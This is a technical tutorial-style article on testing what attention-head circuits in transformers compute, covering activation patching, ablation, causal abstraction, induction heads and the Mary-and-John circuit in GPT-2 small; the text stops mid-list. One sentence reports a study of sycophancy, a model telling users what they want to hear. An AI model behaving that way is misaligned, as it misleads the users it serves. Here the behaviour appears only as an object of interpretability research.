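# Testing what an identified attention-head circuit in a transformer actually computes

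## What an attention-head circuit is, and why finding one does not say what it computes

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, takes in a text and gives a score to every possible next word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how the network arrives at these scores. They often start with one narrow behaviour, such as repeating a name from earlier in the text, and look for the parts of the network that produce it. For many behaviours, they find a fairly short list of attention heads, the units that carry information from one place in the text to another. This list does not show what the heads compute, which is harder to determine. They might react to particular words, follow an exact rule, or carry something more abstract that many wordings share.

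### From tokens to attention heads

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each token position, the network keeps a vector called the residual stream. It starts as a vector for the token itself, and each layer reads it and adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and only holds the sum of everything the layers have written. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

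Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately, while attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 small, a much-studied OpenAI model, has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each.

Take one head at work at position i. It multiplies the residual stream there by a matrix to get a query, and multiplies the stream at position i and at every earlier position j by another matrix to get keys. The dot product of the query with each key measures how well they match, and a softmax turns these matches into attention weights A_ij that add up to one. That settles where the head reads. What it copies depends on two other matrices, W_V (value) and W_O (output):

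output at i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

where x_j is the residual stream at position j. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two operations are separable. A head could keep its attention weights exactly as they are and copy something else entirely, so a description of a head has to cover both halves.

Attention weights on their own can also mislead. They must add up to one, so a head with nothing to match still puts its attention somewhere, usually on the start of the text. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found that about 60 percent of attention in the open model Mistral-7B goes to these default positions.

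### Removing and replacing activations

A circuit is a set of model components, here mostly attention heads, and the connections between them that together produce a behaviour. Researchers find circuits by changing the network's activations (the intermediate vectors it computes) and observing how the output changes.

Researchers usually measure a head's effect by the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a specific wrong answer. For example, given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model might give Mary a logit of 16 and John 13. The difference is 3, which makes Mary e³, or about 20, times as probable as John. If switching off one head changes the logits to 15 and 14, the difference drops to 1, so the head contributed much of the model's preference for Mary over John. If the logits instead become 12 and 9, the difference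 is still 3, so the head helped the model produce a name but did not affect which one.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than the alternatives, partly because components add to logits in much the same way as they add to the residual stream. They also warn that it can mislead. If a model initially favours the wrong name, with a logit difference of −3, an intervention that only damages the model will make all its logits more similar and bring the difference closer to zero. This looks like a partial repair, so it helps to check the individual logits too.

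Ablating a head, or switching it off, means replacing its output with something else. The simplest replacement is zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later layers may depend on the head's average output as a kind of constant. Mean ablation inserts that average, taken over a set of reference prompts. This removes whatever varies between the prompts, such as which name comes next, but keeps whatever they share, such as the fact that a name comes next. Resample ablation inserts the head's output on some other prompt. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that mean ablation inserts the average activation, whereas resample ablation averages the effects of many separate swaps. If a head outputs +1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the rest, mean ablation inserts 0, a value the head never produces.

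The choice of ablation method can change which components seem to matter. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes a tiny transformer built from a known program, in which one connection supplies only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same for every prompt, so resampling leaves them intact and the connection looks dispensable. Zeroing removes them, and the connection looks essential. Both results are correct, because resampling tests whether the connection carries anything that varies between prompts, while zeroing tests whether it carries anything at all.

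Activation patching makes the same kind of swap as resampling, but with a second prompt chosen for the purpose. Heimersheim and Nanda's example concerns how a model recalls the location of a landmark:

1. Pick two prompts that differ in one fact, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt (the source prompt) and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt (the receiving prompt), but overwrite one activation, say the output of one head, with the saved one. Everything downstream recomputes as normal.
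4. See how far the logits have moved from Rome towards Paris.
5. Repeat for the other components.

A component that changes the answer carries information about the landmark, or at least something that depends on the landmark. What the experiment can find depends on the pair of prompts. With "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the source, the same steps would locate the components that respond to the language. The experiment misses any component that behaves the same on both prompts, however important it is to the model's answer.

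The direction of a patch also matters. Patching an activation from a prompt where the behaviour works into one where it fails tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse patch tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads can do the same job, the two tests give different results, because restoring one head brings the behaviour back but corrupting only one changes nothing.

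### What a good score leaves open

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used these tools in *Interpretability in the Wild* to find a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small for the Mary-and-John task, and proposed three criteria for judging it. F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model M, and F(C) is the average that remains after mean ablation of everything outside the circuit C.

A circuit C is faithful to the full model M if |F(M) − F(C)| is small, where F measures average performance on the task. "Interpretability in the Wild" reports a difference of 0.46 against a full-model average of 3.56, so its circuit kept 87 percent of the model's performance.

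Faithfulness is not enough when a model has redundant components. If a model contained two duplicate circuits and either one sufficed, one alone would pass as faithful even though half the mechanism was missing. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads they had identified as writing the name into the output, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over. They therefore also required completeness. For every subset K of the circuit C, removing K from the circuit should give about the same result as removing K from the whole model M, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should stay small. A third criterion, minimality, excludes unnecessary components. For every component v in the circuit, there should be some set K such that removing v after K has been removed changes F substantially.

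Their circuit did well on minimality, with every component accounting for at least 1 percent of the original logit difference. It did less well on completeness. Random subsets gave small gaps, but a search for bad cases found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. The 87 percent score also depends on the ablation method. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100 percent, meaning that the circuit typically produced a larger logit difference than the full model.

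Even perfect scores, though, would not establish what the heads compute. F takes a set of components and returns a number. The formulas use no description of any component, so changing every label in the circuit diagram would not change any score.

Wang and colleagues knew this, so they ran separate checks on the functions they proposed. They showed, for instance, that the main name-writing heads copy names (a copy score above 95 percent, against less than 20 for an average head). They left other parts open. Two heads in the circuit pass the standard test for one well-known function but do a different job here, and the paper does not work out how. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) criticizes the work for giving a blueprint at the level of heads without explaining what the underlying computations mean. This criticism is fair for those two heads, but a bit harsh given the copying check.

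Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this order of work "where-then-what" and tested whether the "what" is unique. They trained networks small enough for them to enumerate every explanation, including one with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). Many different circuits reproduced the network perfectly. A single circuit could also be read as several incompatible sequences of logic gates, each consistent with its activations. Nobody can run that enumeration on a language model, but the first result, that circuits are not unique, does seem to carry over. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites work that found structurally different circuits, all sparse and faithful, for the same task in large language models.

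### One head, three descriptions

A candidate description is a proposed statement of what a circuit computes, precise enough to predict the outcome of an intervention. Most proposals for attention heads belong to one of three kinds:

- A surface token pattern refers only to which tokens appear and where.
- A precise rule gives an exact procedure from the relevant inputs to the output.
- An abstract state is a property, such as a class or a task, that many different wordings can share.

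The induction head is an example of how all three can fit the same evidence. In a sequence A B … A, an induction head at the second A attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next. Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in small transformers. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the residual stream one position later, so the stream at B also contains information about A. The induction head uses that information to compute its key at B, so its query at the second A matches that key. Its value and output matrices then copy B.

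The standard test for induction heads uses random tokens, so knowledge of language doesn't help. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head as one that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) describes a typical version of the test, which uses 50 random tokens repeated four times. About 3 percent of the heads in the open model Llama-3-8B put an average of at least 0.3 of their attention on the tokens that prefix matching predicts, and some reach 0.98.

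Suppose the random text contains "lamp river seven coat" and later repeats "lamp river seven". A head that matches one identical token finds the earlier "seven", and a head that matches longer runs finds the earlier "lamp river seven". A head that matches meaning also finds the earlier "seven", since no word is closer in meaning to "seven" than itself. All three then attend to "coat", so a score of 0.98 is equally consistent with each of them.

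Each description has some support in real models. The single-token version is the usual textbook account, though Olsson and colleagues define it more loosely, with "current and/or recent tokens". For longer runs, Oskin compared the attention that Mistral-7B's heads give to a token with their average attention at the same distance. Tokens that followed a one-token match got 1.71 times the average, those after a two-token match 3.80 times, and those after a match of three or more 4.6 times. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, turn this into a precise rule. Each earlier context gets a weight of e raised to the sum of β_r over the positions r where it agrees with the current context. If only the β for the latest token differs from zero, the rule reduces to single-token matching, and if every β is very large, only complete matches count. The two descriptions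 are therefore the ends of one scale, and the line between a surface token pattern and a precise rule is not always sharp. The rule, however, also specifies how much weight each partial match gets.

The case for meaning comes partly from the same heads. Olsson and colleagues show an induction head that attends to the corresponding words when a sentence reappears in French or German, and another that attends to earlier lines of the same category (such as a month and an animal, or a colour and a fruit). The second puts about 65 percent of its attention on lines of the right category, compared with about 25 percent if it attended equally to all four categories. On the random-token test, the standard test for literal matching, these two heads score 0.85 and 0.94 for prefix matching, both higher than the 0.75 scored by the paper's example of a literal copying head.

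Newer work supports the same conclusion. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identifies a separate set of heads that copy whole word meanings. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies prompts that pair sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after pleasant experiences and "bar" after bad ones. It finds heads that are "in effect, induction heads keyed on a class". Replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the other class lowered the log-probability margin of the right label by 2.87 on average, while replacing it with a different sentence of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08.

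Olsson and colleagues offer two explanations for heads that show both literal and abstract matching, and do not choose between them. The head may follow a general rule of matching similar things, with identical tokens as the extreme case. Or it may match literally when its input comes straight from the tokens, and abstractly when earlier layers have given, for example, an English word and its French translation a shared representation. The second explanation is possible because a head past the first layer compares residual-stream vectors, which can match because the words are the same or because an earlier layer has written the same information into both.

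## Stating the candidate descriptions so that they predict different outcomes

All three accounts of the induction head passed the random-token test, and running it on more random text would not have distinguished them. Telling them apart requires stating each account precisely enough to predict an experiment's result, and choosing an experiment for which the predictions differ.

### From a sentence to a causal model

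The description "the head keeps track of brackets" is too vague to predict much. Researchers replace descriptions like this with a causal model, a small program made of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from other variables. A neural network is also a causal model, but a much larger one, with activations as variables and weights as rules. Researchers then test whether the small model is a simplified but accurate version of the large one, a relation called causal abstraction.

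Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the procedure with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One candidate causal model first computes an intermediate variable S = x + y, then outputs S + z. The researcher matches S with the activation at some location L in the network. To test the match, the researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6), saves the activation at L, and inserts it while the network processes (1, 2, 3). If L holds x + y, the output should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

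A swap can easily fail to distinguish two candidate descriptions, as it does with these numbers. If L holds y + z, the swap brings in 5 + 6 and the output is 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, the same as if L holds x + y. With (4, 5, 7) as the source, the predicted output is 12 if L holds x + y, 13 if it holds y + z, and 16 if it holds the whole sum.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines the matching, or alignment, more exactly. Each variable in the small model has its own group of activations and a map from their values to the variable's values. Activations that belong to no variable go into a leftover group. A description can therefore simplify a network by leaving out activations, combining several into one variable, or treating different values as the same.

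A description of a head can be true of every prompt in a study and still be too narrow. The paper borrows an example from philosophy about a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. The bird pecks at a crimson target, but "crimson causes pecking" is misleading because scarlet would have worked too. Likewise, "the head responds to an opening round bracket" is too narrow if a square bracket or a dash would have the same effect.

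For an attention head, the natural activation to match with a variable is the head's output at one token position, but a variable may be spread across several units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tiny network with two hidden units that each hold a mixture of two inputs. Matching one unit to each input fails, but rotating the pair of units by 20 degrees, so that each new axis holds one input, makes the same causal model fit perfectly. A failed swap is therefore evidence against a description and its alignment (the choice of which activations to match with which variables) together, and finding out which is wrong takes more work.

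### Making the same swap in the network and the causal model

An interchange intervention is activation patching with a prediction attached. The researcher runs both the network and the causal model on a source input, and saves the activation from one and the value of the matching variable from the other. Both then process a receiving input with the saved value inserted, and the researcher compares their outputs. The score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), is the share of swaps on which the outputs agree:

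IIA = (1/|D|) · Σ_(b,s)∈D 1[ N_{H←H(s)}(b) = C_{V←V(s)}(b) ]

D is the set of pairs of a receiving input b and a source input s. N is the network, C is the causal model, and H is the activation matched with the variable V. The subscript H←H(s) means that H is set to its value on s. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a benchmark with the same standard, under which a variable faithfully summarises a component if intervening on either has the same effect. If b and s are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the score is ordinary accuracy.

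The score can differ a lot from ordinary accuracy, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) show in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. Their example network computes "and", so it should output true only if both inputs are true, with true coded as 1 and false as 0. Unit 1 computes 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second, and unit 2 computes 0.05 times the first plus 0.5 times the second. The network adds the two units, subtracts 1, and outputs true if the result is above zero.

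| Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum minus 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| false, false | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

The network answers correctly on all four inputs. The obvious description is that unit 1 holds the first input, unit 2 holds the second, and the output combines them. We can test this by copying unit 1's value from a run on (true, false) into a run on (false, true). The causal model then has two true values and outputs true, but the network computes 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05 and outputs false.

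The swap fails because each unit also contains a little of the other input. On (true, true), these two contributions of 0.05 each lift the sum from 0.95 to 1.05, just over the threshold, and the swap removes them. With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two units to swap, there are 32 swaps. Six fail, so the score is 26/32, or 81.25 percent.

Even that overstates how well the network matches the causal model. The causal model predicts false for 24 of the 32 swaps, so a network that always answered false would score 75 percent. Geiger and colleagues (2021) focus on "impactful" pairs, where the causal model predicts that the swap will change the output. There are eight such pairs here, and the network gets four right.

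A single training step that pushed the network towards the causal model's answer on one failed swap raised the score to 100 percent. The description is true of the network only after this step, even though the network's ordinary answers to all four possible inputs stayed the same.

### An invented example: a head that helps close an aside

Take an invented example. Researchers have found a head that raises the model's scores for closing marks, such as a closing bracket or the second dash of a pair, while other components choose between the marks. They have three candidate descriptions of when the head does this:

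- **Last bracket:** the most recent bracket is an opening one.
- **Bracket count:** the text so far has opened more brackets than it has closed.
- **Aside:** the text is inside an aside, whatever punctuation marks it.

The candidate descriptions are a surface token pattern, a precise rule and an abstract state. As causal models, they differ only in how they compute a single intermediate variable, whose value is yes or no. In all three, a yes makes the closing marks more likely.

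The receiving prompt is a sentence with no aside, such as "The train was late again". The researchers replace the head's output at the last token of this prompt with its output at the last token of a source prompt, then check whether the scores for closing marks rise.

| Source prompt | Last bracket | Bracket count | Aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | no rise | no rise | no rise |
| (a (b) c | no rise | rise | rise |
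| a – b, where the dash opens an aside | no rise | no rise | rise |

All the candidates predict the same result for the source "(a)", so repeating the test cannot distinguish between them. In "(a (b) c", the latest bracket is a closing one but the outer bracket is still open, so a rise would rule out the last-bracket candidate. The dash prompt contains no brackets, so only the aside candidate predicts a rise.

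The last-bracket candidate predicts no rise on any of the three sources, so this design can't distinguish it from a head with no effect. The researchers should therefore add "(a" as a fourth source. All three candidates predict a rise on it, so it can't separate them, but a rise would show that patching this head can change the scores.

A small difference in wording can greatly change what a description predicts, as one real circuit shows. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero, which makes circuits easier to read. One circuit decides whether to close a list with one square bracket or two. Its first head averages an opening-bracket signal over all the tokens so far, though it could easily be described as counting the opening brackets. A later head turns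 that average into a yes or no for "nested list".

Counting and averaging give different results as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Length should make no difference if the head counts, but if it averages, the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones, which it did.

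Gao and colleagues also put an unmatched opening bracket in a code comment before a flat list, and the circuit wrongly predicted two closing brackets. This confirms that the circuit does not check where a bracket belongs. But an exact count of every bracket would produce the same error, so only the long lists distinguish the two descriptions.

### Where candidates come from

Researchers usually get their first ideas about what a head does from its attention patterns. If a head attends from the end of a sentence to an earlier opening bracket, they might reasonably guess that it has something to do with closing brackets. Turning such patterns into labels requires some arbitrary choices. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) assigns roles to heads from their attention statistics, and halving or doubling the thresholds changed 7 to 35 percent of the labels.

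A striking pattern may also have little effect on the output. In a study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that removing the head with the largest shift in attention barely changed the outputs. The paper's explanation is that earlier layers had already written the sycophantic state into the residual stream, and the shift in attention was only a consequence of it.

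Copying scores, like the one Wang and colleagues used for their name-writing heads, measure whether a head's value and output matrices raise the logit of the name the head reads. A high copying score does not show why the head attends to one name over another.

A newer method breaks down the attention score itself. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, a report from Anthropic, take this score, the dot product of query and key, and merge the query and key matrices into one matrix, W_QK. They use sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few more interpretable directions, or features. Leaving aside a bias and an error term, the attention score is then a sum over pairs of features:

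score = Σ_a Σ_b f_a · W_QK · g_b

Here f_a is a feature's contribution at the query position and g_b is a feature's contribution at the key position. Sorting the terms by size shows which feature pairs account for most of the score. The report calls these terms query-key (QK) attributions.

One of its examples is a typical induction prompt, "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The attributions suggest that the relevant heads combine a general preference for names with a more specific match to names of aunts and uncles, which looks more like an abstract state than a literal match. When the name is "Aunt Mary Sue" and the repeated text ends in "Mary", a feature for "Mary" also matches a feature for "token after Mary", independently of the aunt-and-uncle match. So the literal and abstract descriptions can both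 be partly right about the same computation.

Kamath and colleagues treat readings like these as hypotheses. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key side of a chosen set of heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. They note that the attributions do not fully explain the attention pattern, because the softmax depends on the scores at all positions, so a head may attend to one token mainly because the others have low scores. They also note that their labels for heads describe only the prompt under study.

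All three kinds of evidence come from observing the network without intervening on it. If the invented head attended to the opening bracket in a prompt like "(a", all three candidates would still be possible. Observation can also reveal information that the network never uses. In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that try to read a property off an activation, on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The probes detected the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location tested, but interchange interventions showed that this information affected the answer at only a few. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) similarly holds that attention maps are useful for generating hypotheses, but that establishing what drives behaviour takes a causal test.

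### Choosing between candidates

Researchers should write down their predictions before they see the results. Suppose they test the bracket head on "1) a (b", where the first closing bracket belongs to a list number. The text has opened one bracket and closed one, so the bracket-count candidate predicts no rise in the scores. If the scores do rise, someone could amend the candidate to fit by adding that the count never drops below zero. The amended rule may be true, but this result can't count as evidence for it. Testing it requires a new prediction on a new prompt.

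Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw on the philosophy of science to make this more formal. They call an explanation E hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of log(Acc(E)) − k(E), where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) measures the complexity of E. This means no small edit to E raises log(Acc(E)) by more than it raises k(E). They also value fruitfulness, which is success on data that was not available when the explanation was made. Researchers are unlikely to calculate k(E) for a claim about an attention head, but the formula shows what is wrong with adding an exception after every failure.

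A description should also specify the intermediate steps exactly. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate the formula (A and B) or C. The formula (A or C) and (B or C) gives the same answer for every combination of inputs, so separating the two requires swapping an intermediate value between inputs rather than running ordinary prompts. For example, suppose only B is true in the receiving input, only C is true in the source, and the source's first intermediate value replaces the receiving input's. If that value is "A and B", it is false in the source, so the output stays false. If it is "A or C", it is true in the source, so the output becomes true. Li and colleagues concluded from their own swaps that the model uses (A and B) or C.

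The same experiment shows why the range of inputs matters. At one location, the description "this activation holds the final answer" scored about 78 percent. When the researchers sorted the inputs by which swaps worked, the well-explained group consisted mostly of inputs where "A and B" was false. On those inputs the final answer equals C, so a swap gives the same result whether the activation holds the final answer or only C.

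A high score on part of the range may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Li and colleagues tested a part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that was supposed to hold the language spoken in a city. It scored 14.3 percent overall, but about 98 percent within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Swaps within either group should leave the language unchanged, so the 98 percent shows mainly that the swaps did no damage.

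A description gains more support from passing a test if it rules out more of the possible outcomes. Each of the three sources in the table can either produce a rise or not, which makes eight possible patterns. Each of the three candidate descriptions allows only one of them. The description "the head is sensitive to bracket structure" may allow all eight, so it could hardly fail, and we would learn very little about the head if it passed.

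Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, found an extreme case of this in a version of GPT-2 small that adds three numbers. They compared causal models whose intermediate variable was one of the numbers, the sum of two, or the sum of all three. The causal model with the complete sum scored perfectly at every layer, including early layers where the network had not added anything yet. This model only requires that some part of the residual stream determines the answer, and copying enough of the stream from one run to another changes the answer to match. The more informative candidate, in which the network adds the first two numbers before the third, was only partly accurate in the middle layers. Pîslar and colleagues therefore consider both a description's accuracy and the number of inputs for which it proposes any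 internal structure.

A description can seem specific but omit the point in dispute. In their 2023 work on alignments, Geiger and colleagues studied a language model that judges whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". When activations were swapped between inputs, a variable for whether the first word entails the second scored 100 percent. That score alone doesn't show that the model holds the relation as an abstract state, because the same activations split almost perfectly, with scores of 97 to 98 percent, into parts that hold the identities of the two words. Anything that stores both words also fixes the relation between them, so the swaps had changed the relation by changing the words. These results are consistent with the description "holds the relation", but would have ruled out "holds the relation and no longer holds the words".

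## Building switched prompts and choosing which activation to move

The swaps in that entailment experiment changed both the words and the relation between them, so they could not show which of the two the model uses. Separating them requires a pair of prompts that differ in only one. The choice of which activation to move also matters, because the same pair can give different results at different places in the network.

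### Changing one feature of a prompt

Indirect object identification, one of the most studied tasks in circuit research, is a good task for learning how to build prompt pairs. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Researchers can vary the names, their order, and which one is repeated.

A switched prompt is a copy of a prompt with one chosen feature changed. It should have as many tokens as the original, so that each position has a counterpart. Wang and colleagues used only single-token names, places and objects. Replacing John with a two-token name would have shifted every later word by one position, and a patch at a numbered position would have put one word's activation in another word's place.

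The replacement should also be the same kind of word. Researchers studying how a small transformer completes docstrings, the descriptions programmers write inside Python functions, replaced the keyword "param" with "arg", assuming the two were equivalent. But one of the heads treated "param" specially, so the swap changed more than they intended.

Some early patching work added random noise to the vectors of a prompt's key words instead of using a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two approaches on the Mary-and-John task. On ordinary prompts, the heads that copy the answer into the output give it 58 percent of their attention. Changing the second John to Mary makes a normal prompt with the answer John, and these heads attended to John in the same way. With noise, they divided their attention almost evenly,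 26 percent on Mary and 21 percent on John. Restoring the activations of a group of earlier heads then recovered only 49 percent of the logit difference, compared with 104 percent after the name change. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states that never arise in training, and they recommend replacing words whenever a suitable substitute exists.

Researchers should also check that the model answers both prompts correctly. If it gets the source prompt wrong, the saved activation may carry the wrong name, so a failed swap is weak evidence against the description. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, discards every item on which the model gets either prompt wrong. GPT-2 small answers 92 percent of the benchmark's Mary-and-John prompts correctly. Because of this filter, the results don't explain the model's errors.

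The last step before running anything is to write down what each candidate description predicts. Suppose some heads steer the model away from John. They might pass on the repeated name ("John"), or they might pass on its position in the opening clause ("the second of the two names"). The simplest switched prompt changes a single word:

- Receiving prompt: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
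- Source prompt: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: John)

The prompts differ by one word, but that word changes two features. The repeated name is now Mary instead of John, and it comes first in the opening clause instead of second. Both candidates predict that the swap will move the answer from Mary to John, so the result can't distinguish them. To change only the position, researchers have to exchange the first two names, which alters two words.

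The one-word switch is still the right choice for some purposes, such as finding out which heads are enough to move the answer. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) uses it for this. On each of 2,048 pairs of prompts, the experiment swaps all 16,384 possible combinations of the 14 heads with the largest individual effects. This shows exactly which combinations move the answer, regardless of what information the heads carry.

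A pair can also fail to test a candidate that is equally wrong on both prompts. In the docstring task, a function might take the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last", which its docstring describes one per line. After the lines for "load" and "size", the model should predict "files". The researchers found heads that look up "size" in the function's definition and copy the argument two tokens later, just past the comma. But "size" also appears in the docstring, and a reader asked why the model doesn't copy the token two places after that occurrence.

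The experiments could not test this. They compared the original prompt with copies in which random words replaced some of the argument names, and the token in question was a wrong answer in all of them. A mechanism that copied this token would have hurt performance equally on the original and the copies, so the comparison could not have detected it. A test would need a switched prompt that changes this token, and a check on whether the token's own score changes.

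The same researchers had designed their prompts to control for two other methods the model could have used, counting lines and eliminating the arguments that the docstring had already described. They added extra names to the definition so that both methods would give a wrong answer. The model's accuracy fell from about 75 to 56 percent, perhaps because it had partly relied on these methods or because the new prompts were less natural.

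### The heads behind the task

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small seems to identify the names, discard the one that repeats, and output the one that is left. Most of its heads belong to six classes.

| Class | Works at | Attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | the word after the first John | the first John | mark this word as following "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | the second John | the first John | signal that the name has appeared before |
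| Induction heads | the second John | the word after the first John | give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | the final "to" | the second John | steer the name movers away from John |
| Name mover heads | the final "to" | Mary | copy the name into the output |
| Negative name mover heads | the final "to" | Mary | lower the score of the name |

A seventh class, the backup heads, takes over when researchers remove the name movers. Head labels give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero, so 7.3 is head 3 in layer 7.

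The switched prompt affects which of these heads a search finds. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second John and patched one head at a time, they detected only one of the three name movers. When they changed the two names in the opening clause instead, almost every version of their method found all three. They attribute this to the new names showing up wherever the model handles the names themselves, which is what the name movers do.

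The choice of measure can also hide heads. After the change to the second John, Mary's probability was already down to 3 percent on average. Head 11.10, a negative name mover, could lower it by at most those 3 percentage points, so it did not stand out when Zhang and Nanda measured probability, though it did when they measured the logit difference.

### Choosing which activation to move

Moving the whole residual stream at one token position is the least specific option, while moving one head's output is more specific. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream to find the layers and positions that matter, then testing single heads, and only then the connections between them.

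The layer matters as much as the position. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) recommends moving an activation from a point where all the relevant information has arrived and no later head has read it yet. In GPT-2 small, the duplicate token and induction heads have finished writing at the second John by the end of layer 6, and the S-inhibition heads read from there in layers 7 and 8. Moving the residual stream at the second John just after layer 6 therefore captures the whole signal. Part of the signal is still missing one layer earlier, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 have already read the old version one layer later.

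Patching a single position may be enough in some models but not others. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports an experiment on six language models performing this task. The experiment removes a small set of directions from the residual stream at the second John, at the final "to", or at both, and scores the model on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In GPT-2 small, removal at the second John alone lowered the score to 0.52. The other five models still scored between 0.76 and 0.88 after that removal. They fell to 0.55 or lower only after removal at both positions or, in some of them, after removal of many more directions at one position. Patching only the second John in those five models could therefore miss part of the mechanism.

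Researchers can also patch a head's query, key or value separately. A new query or key changes where the head attends, while a new value changes what it copies. Wang and colleagues wanted to know why the name movers attend to Mary. They had already shown that these heads copy whichever name they attend to, so the values could not explain the choice. The keys at Mary's position were also unlikely to explain it, because Mary appears before any name has repeated. The most likely explanation was therefore the query at the final "to".

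The next question was which earlier heads shape that query. An ordinary patch of an early head affects everything downstream of it, so it can't show which later head used the change. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to follow one connection at a time. For the connection from head 8.6 to the name movers' queries, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the receiving prompt and on the source prompt, and save the activations from both runs.
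2. Run the receiving prompt again with the output of 8.6 from the source prompt. Hold every other head at its saved output from the receiving prompt, and let the MLP layers recompute.
3. During this run, save the queries that the name movers compute from the altered residual stream.
4. Run the receiving prompt once more, insert only those queries, and let everything after them recompute.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the original run.

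Step 2 blocks every route from 8.6 to the name movers that passes through another head, so any change in step 5 comes from the direct connection, which here includes routes through MLP layers. Wang and colleagues ran this procedure on each head in turn, using source prompts with three unrelated names so that no name repeated. The four heads with a large effect on the name movers' queries were 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These are the S-inhibition heads, where "S" stands for the subject, John.

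Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that look identical under ordinary patching. Head A might affect the output only through head B, or it might affect the output directly while B reads A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching the path from A straight to the output changes the output only if A affects it directly.

### The repeated name or its position

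When Wang and colleagues patched all four S-inhibition heads at once, the name movers paid more attention to the first John. So the heads normally steer attention away from him, either by passing on his name or by passing on his position. To find out which, Wang and colleagues built source prompts from three changes:

- Exchanging the names in the opening clause gives "John and Mary … John". The repeated name is still John, but it now stands first.
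- Changing the name in the second half gives "Mary and John … Mary". Both the repeated name and its position are different.
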